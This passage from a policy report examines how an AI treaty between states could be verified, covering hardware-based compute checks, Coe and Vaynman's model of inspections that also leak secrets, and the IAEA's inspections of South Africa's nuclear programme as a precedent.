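| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden models, false test results | Could start soon, with unclear results |
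| Cloud billing and power records | Roughly how much computing a site does | Exist, but an inspector needs cooperation |
| Power sensors on chips | Hidden training | Kimpson's test on one chip |
| Fingerprints of data-centre traffic | Undeclared work | A research proposal |
| Rerunning declared training | Whether the developer trained a model as it claims | Proposed, with technical problems unsolved |
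| Secured testing | Whether a reported score is real | Some hardware exists, but no agreed system |
| Meters built into chips | Total computing done | Not built |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that equipment that shows evidence of tampering would be enough, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use, and that governments should not wait for equipment that nobody can tamper with.

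### When checking reveals too much

Better technology would not help if states refused to let anyone use it. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, although it would save both sides a great deal of money, because states refuse to admit inspectors who could also learn things that would help a rival defeat them. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

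A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Let $\tau$ be the chance that inspectors would catch a state breaking a deal. Cheating gains the state 30 if it succeeds and costs it 20 if inspectors catch it, so it keeps the deal only if

$$20\tau \ge 30(1-\tau),$$

which means $\tau$ must be at least 0.6. But suppose that inspections good enough to catch cheating with probability $\tau$ also reveal military secrets worth $10\tau$ to the other side, and that the other side would attack if those secrets were worth more than 8. Then $\tau$ can't be above 0.8. Any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.8 satisfies both states. If the secrets were worth $16\tau$, the upper limit would fall to 0.5, and no level of inspection would work. The inspected state would refuse anything thorough enough to reassure its rival.

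Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections did not also expose military weaknesses, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States also do not need inspectors if each can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

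Frontier AI capabilities look hard to verify without revealing other sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian technology, and they give cyber weapons as an example. An inspector counting chips in an AI data centre might also learn how the building gets its power and cooling, which could help a saboteur. The same servers may hold model weights, customers' data and military work, which a visit could expose.

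The trade-off also depends on how open a society is. Inspections should expose fewer secrets where journalists already report on the industry and civilian companies own the sites. That describes the United States better than China, so China may find foreign visitors to its data centres more threatening. The United States may be more reluctant to let anyone examine its companies' models. A deal might let each side be more open where it is less worried about exposing secrets, but the two sides would then have to check each other in different ways.

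Limiting what inspectors can see would help protect the inspected state's secrets. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being flown over could examine the aircraft first. A test machine that releases only a score would similarly limit what inspectors learn about a model. But revealing less also makes it harder to notice that the other side has submitted the wrong model.

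### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices, along with the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. It decided to stop in 1989, took the devices apart and melted down the uranium. In 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The treaty did not require it to disclose weapons it no longer had, and it left them out of its declaration. The agency's member states asked inspectors to check whether the declaration was complete.

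This was much harder than checking that the declared material was there, which inspectors could do by measuring it. To look for missing material, they worked out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could have made. An enrichment plant sorts uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of waste that contains less of it. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so

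$$\text{uranium-235 in} = \text{uranium-235 in product} + \text{uranium-235 in waste}.$$

If the declared product and the waste contained less than had gone in, the rest might be in a hidden store.

South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. The inspectors said these were not enough and also obtained accounts, import figures, the records of a second plant, and electricity records from 1980 on. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. Inspectors compared the records with one another, took samples and visited every site they asked to see.

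The uranium didn't quite balance at either plant. One likely reason was that managers had measured the product carefully but not the waste, which they considered nearly worthless. Small errors in measuring the waste can matter a great deal. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, almost all of which comes out as waste. If managers record the waste as 0.4% uranium-235 when it is really 0.375%, their records will understate the uranium-235 in the product by about 25 kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb.

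In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors had visited the Vastrap site in the Kalahari desert, where the air force showed them a metal building that it said was a store and workshop. They found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for nuclear tests, and the agency's report did not mention them.

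President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of its documents, and officials finished the day before his speech. Inspectors had to rely on what was left. They compared log books with the numbers on surviving parts, interviewed staff, and traced the bomb uranium back to the stock that South Africa had declared in 1991 without disclosing the weapons. They also went through thousands of operating records from the pilot plant and explained most of the gap in its uranium balance. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's declared output was consistent with what it could have produced.

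Kelley, who took part in the inspections, thinks the agency was well able to check the uranium but not the weapons, especially after so much evidence had gone (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023). South Africa's cooperation partly made up for this. Kelley's first lesson for future cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it.

An inspector of AI could use some of the same methods. Data centres have electricity records and purchase orders for chips, and their computers can log work in far more detail than a uranium plant could in the 1970s. But AI capability can't be accounted for the way uranium can. If 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing from a plant, they must be somewhere else, whereas a model can be copied without removing the original. A change of method can also produce a much better model from the same amount of computing power, so even perfect accounts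 would not reveal how capable the model was. Inspectors also could not find out what a data centre's owner had trained by taking samples from the ground around it.

South Africa had also closed the pilot plant in 1990, so inspectors were studying a programme that had ended, and its government had given up the weapons and wanted the world to believe it. The United States and China would be letting their main rival inspect programmes that they intend to continue. Inspectors in South Africa also had plenty of time. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA first gave the country its broadest assurance, that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, in its statement for 2010. That was 19 years after the declaration, whereas a report on a frontier model can be out of date within months.
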